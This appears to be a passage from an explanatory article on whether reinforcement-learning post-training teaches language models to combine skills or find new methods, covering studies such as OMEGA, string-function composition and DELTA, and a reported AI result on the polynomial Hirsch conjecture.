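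In the matrix-rank test, training raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points but lowered it on the new ones from 70 to 40 percent. One of the new problems is to find the rank of a checkerboard of ones and zeros with any number of rows. Such a matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2 whatever its size. The trained method reduces one particular matrix step by step, which is unnecessary here and cannot cover every size at once. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training entrenched this method. On the hard edits in MATH-Perturb, models similarly tended to keep using a method that no longer worked.

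A model can pass some of these tests without using a new method. One task is to count the paths across a 10 by 10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall blocks all but one cell of a column. Someone who notices the wall sees at once that there are 10 paths, but adding up the paths cell by cell also gives 10, though it takes longer. Researchers therefore have to read a model's solutions as well as score its answers to tell whether it used a new method.

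### Training on combinations

OMEGA's training contained no combined problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings, with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbours, so *aab* becomes *ab*. Another puts marks around every character. The order matters because adding the marks first separates the two *a*s, so neither is removed.

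The model first learned each function separately by fine-tuning, then practised on some of the functions, either singly or in pairs, without seeing their definitions. The test used combinations of the other functions. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent.

| Second stage | Pairs | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions for pairs | 15 | Below 3 |
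| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27–30 |

The first row agrees with OMEGA. Practice on single functions made the model about 90 percent accurate on those functions but left it unable to chain three of them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5 to 30 percent and on chains of four from 1 to 15 percent, although the model had practised on neither length. Yuan and colleagues argue that OMEGA found so little transfer because its training gave the model no reason to combine anything.

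The model's mistakes changed too. After training on single functions, more than half of its failures on chains of three came from ignoring the combination, for example by analysing only one function. This mistake disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

Practising pairs of functions also helped with Countdown, a different task in which a player must reach a target using given numbers, such as making 64 from 3, 5 and 8 with (3 + 5) × 8. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of Countdown, then used reinforcement learning only on string functions. Practice that included pairs raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17 to 35 percent, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20. A model that had practised pairs but never learned the basic Countdown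 skills failed completely. Combining skills is therefore partly a general ability, but the model must also have the basic skills that the new task requires.

Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning on the same pairs. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a similar difference in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. Their small network learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions helped at first, but the gains levelled off, whereas with reinforcement learning it went on to solve problems that the original network rarely solved even with many more attempts.

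### Why single skills are not enough

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single operations with training on sequences of operations, using the same number of training steps. A single operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Across three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, training on sequences helped with both kinds of task, while training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences.

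He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each operation right 95 percent of the time gets ten in a row right only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Later operations also start from lists the model produced itself, which may look unlike anything in the single-operation training data.

In the hardest version, models had to work through several branches of a calculation and then merge the results. All the models handled single operations easily, but the performance of those trained only on single operations quickly fell to near zero on the full task. Models trained on the full task did much better on short problems, though their performance still declined sharply on longer ones.

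Practice on combined problems has to start at a level where the model sometimes succeeds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on four-step string chains stayed below 3 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning on combined examples, the model reached 40 to 48 percent, depending on the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50 and 61 percent. Similarly, in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five algebra problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two.

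*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with the string-function study, in which no combined examples came before the reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, whereas nearly every attempt at a longer chain fails. A developer who wants a model to apply a discount to a three-school order should therefore begin with a discount on a single order.

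Chaining also works with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second requires a value from the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs reached 69 percent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40 percent when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, accuracy was 78 percent compared with 58.

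These results do not fully answer OMEGA, because most of the later tasks apply one skill after another, and OMEGA deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve this way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) provides some evidence beyond simple chains. Models trained on Countdown could build expressions with shapes they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with expressions that had most of their operations on the right-hand side, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* − *d*)). But none of these studies repeated OMEGA's own combined tests after training on other combinations of the same kind, which would be the most direct comparison.

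### Problems that a model never solves

GRPO needs some successful attempts, so it seems unable to teach a method that the model never uses successfully. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this apparent limit using DELTA, a collection of programming problems. Several of these researchers had also worked on OMEGA.

One family of problems comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the game, so solutions written in it could not have been in any model's training data. In the type of problem they studied most closely, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

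Training with ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, so the model could learn from partly correct programs. This soon stopped helping, and fewer than 1 percent of programs were fully correct, but those were enough for the researchers to switch back to rewarding only full solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the 100 held-out problems.

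Practice on the right related family of problems could replace the partial rewards. Problems about matching repeated colour patterns prepared the model for finding a sequence, but problems that treat the colours as binary digits did not, although they were about as difficult. The useful family shared part of its method with the target, as a structural analogue does. Neither related practice nor partial rewards are guaranteed to work, and on a harder Manufactoria family even partial rewards never led to a full solution.

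The model trained on 742 problems from the same family as the test problems, with feedback on each attempt, so this success is not transfer to an unseen method. OMEGA tested whether a model would change its method without such practice.

DELTA has a closer equivalent, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six kinds of simulation, it solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two kinds, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before training. Sun and colleagues think the results differ from OMEGA's because programming skills can be combined by joining two pieces of code, whereas mathematical problems more often require a new line of reasoning.

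Accuracy stayed near zero on the problems meant to require a new method. These problems had special starting conditions, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. But an accurate general simulation should handle that case too. The failures may come from rounding errors or badly handled collisions, so they are weaker evidence about new methods than OMEGA's word-counting problem.

### New methods in research mathematics

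OMEGA tested a model with seven billion weights after training runs of about 12 hours on 32 chips. Its results are a reasonable warning to someone training a similar model in a similar way, but they do not establish a limit for AI in general.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls "the two big open problems in optimization". Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best combination of quantities within fixed limits. The boxes of shirts would be an example if the school could buy part of a box, and it would then choose three and a third large boxes for about 567 dollars. The permitted combinations form a many-sided shape, often in very many dimensions, and a best combination lies at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves from corner to corner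 along the edges.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short route always exists between any two corners, with the number of edges at most some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open collaboration of mathematicians who tried to settle it in 2010. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture false, and the proof passed the proof checker Lean.

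The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have, whereas earlier polynomial-time algorithms could need more steps when the numbers were longer.

A lucky search may find a counterexample without any new method. The formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions fits in one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains. But no program could have found the Hirsch result by testing shapes one at a time, because the smallest shape in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to Huiberts. The algorithm is even better evidence of a new method, because it is itself a method that specialists had sought for decades. Either result may turn out to combine known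 techniques in an unfamiliar way, and at this level it is hard to distinguish combining methods from inventing one. But the strongest systems can clearly find methods that nobody had given them.

Whether varied training gave them this ability is unknown. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unnamed internal model produced the disproof. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the model used, what instructions it received or how far people guided it. The ability could come from training on many kinds of problem, from long practice on very hard ones, as in the Manufactoria experiment, or from extensive search while working on the problem.
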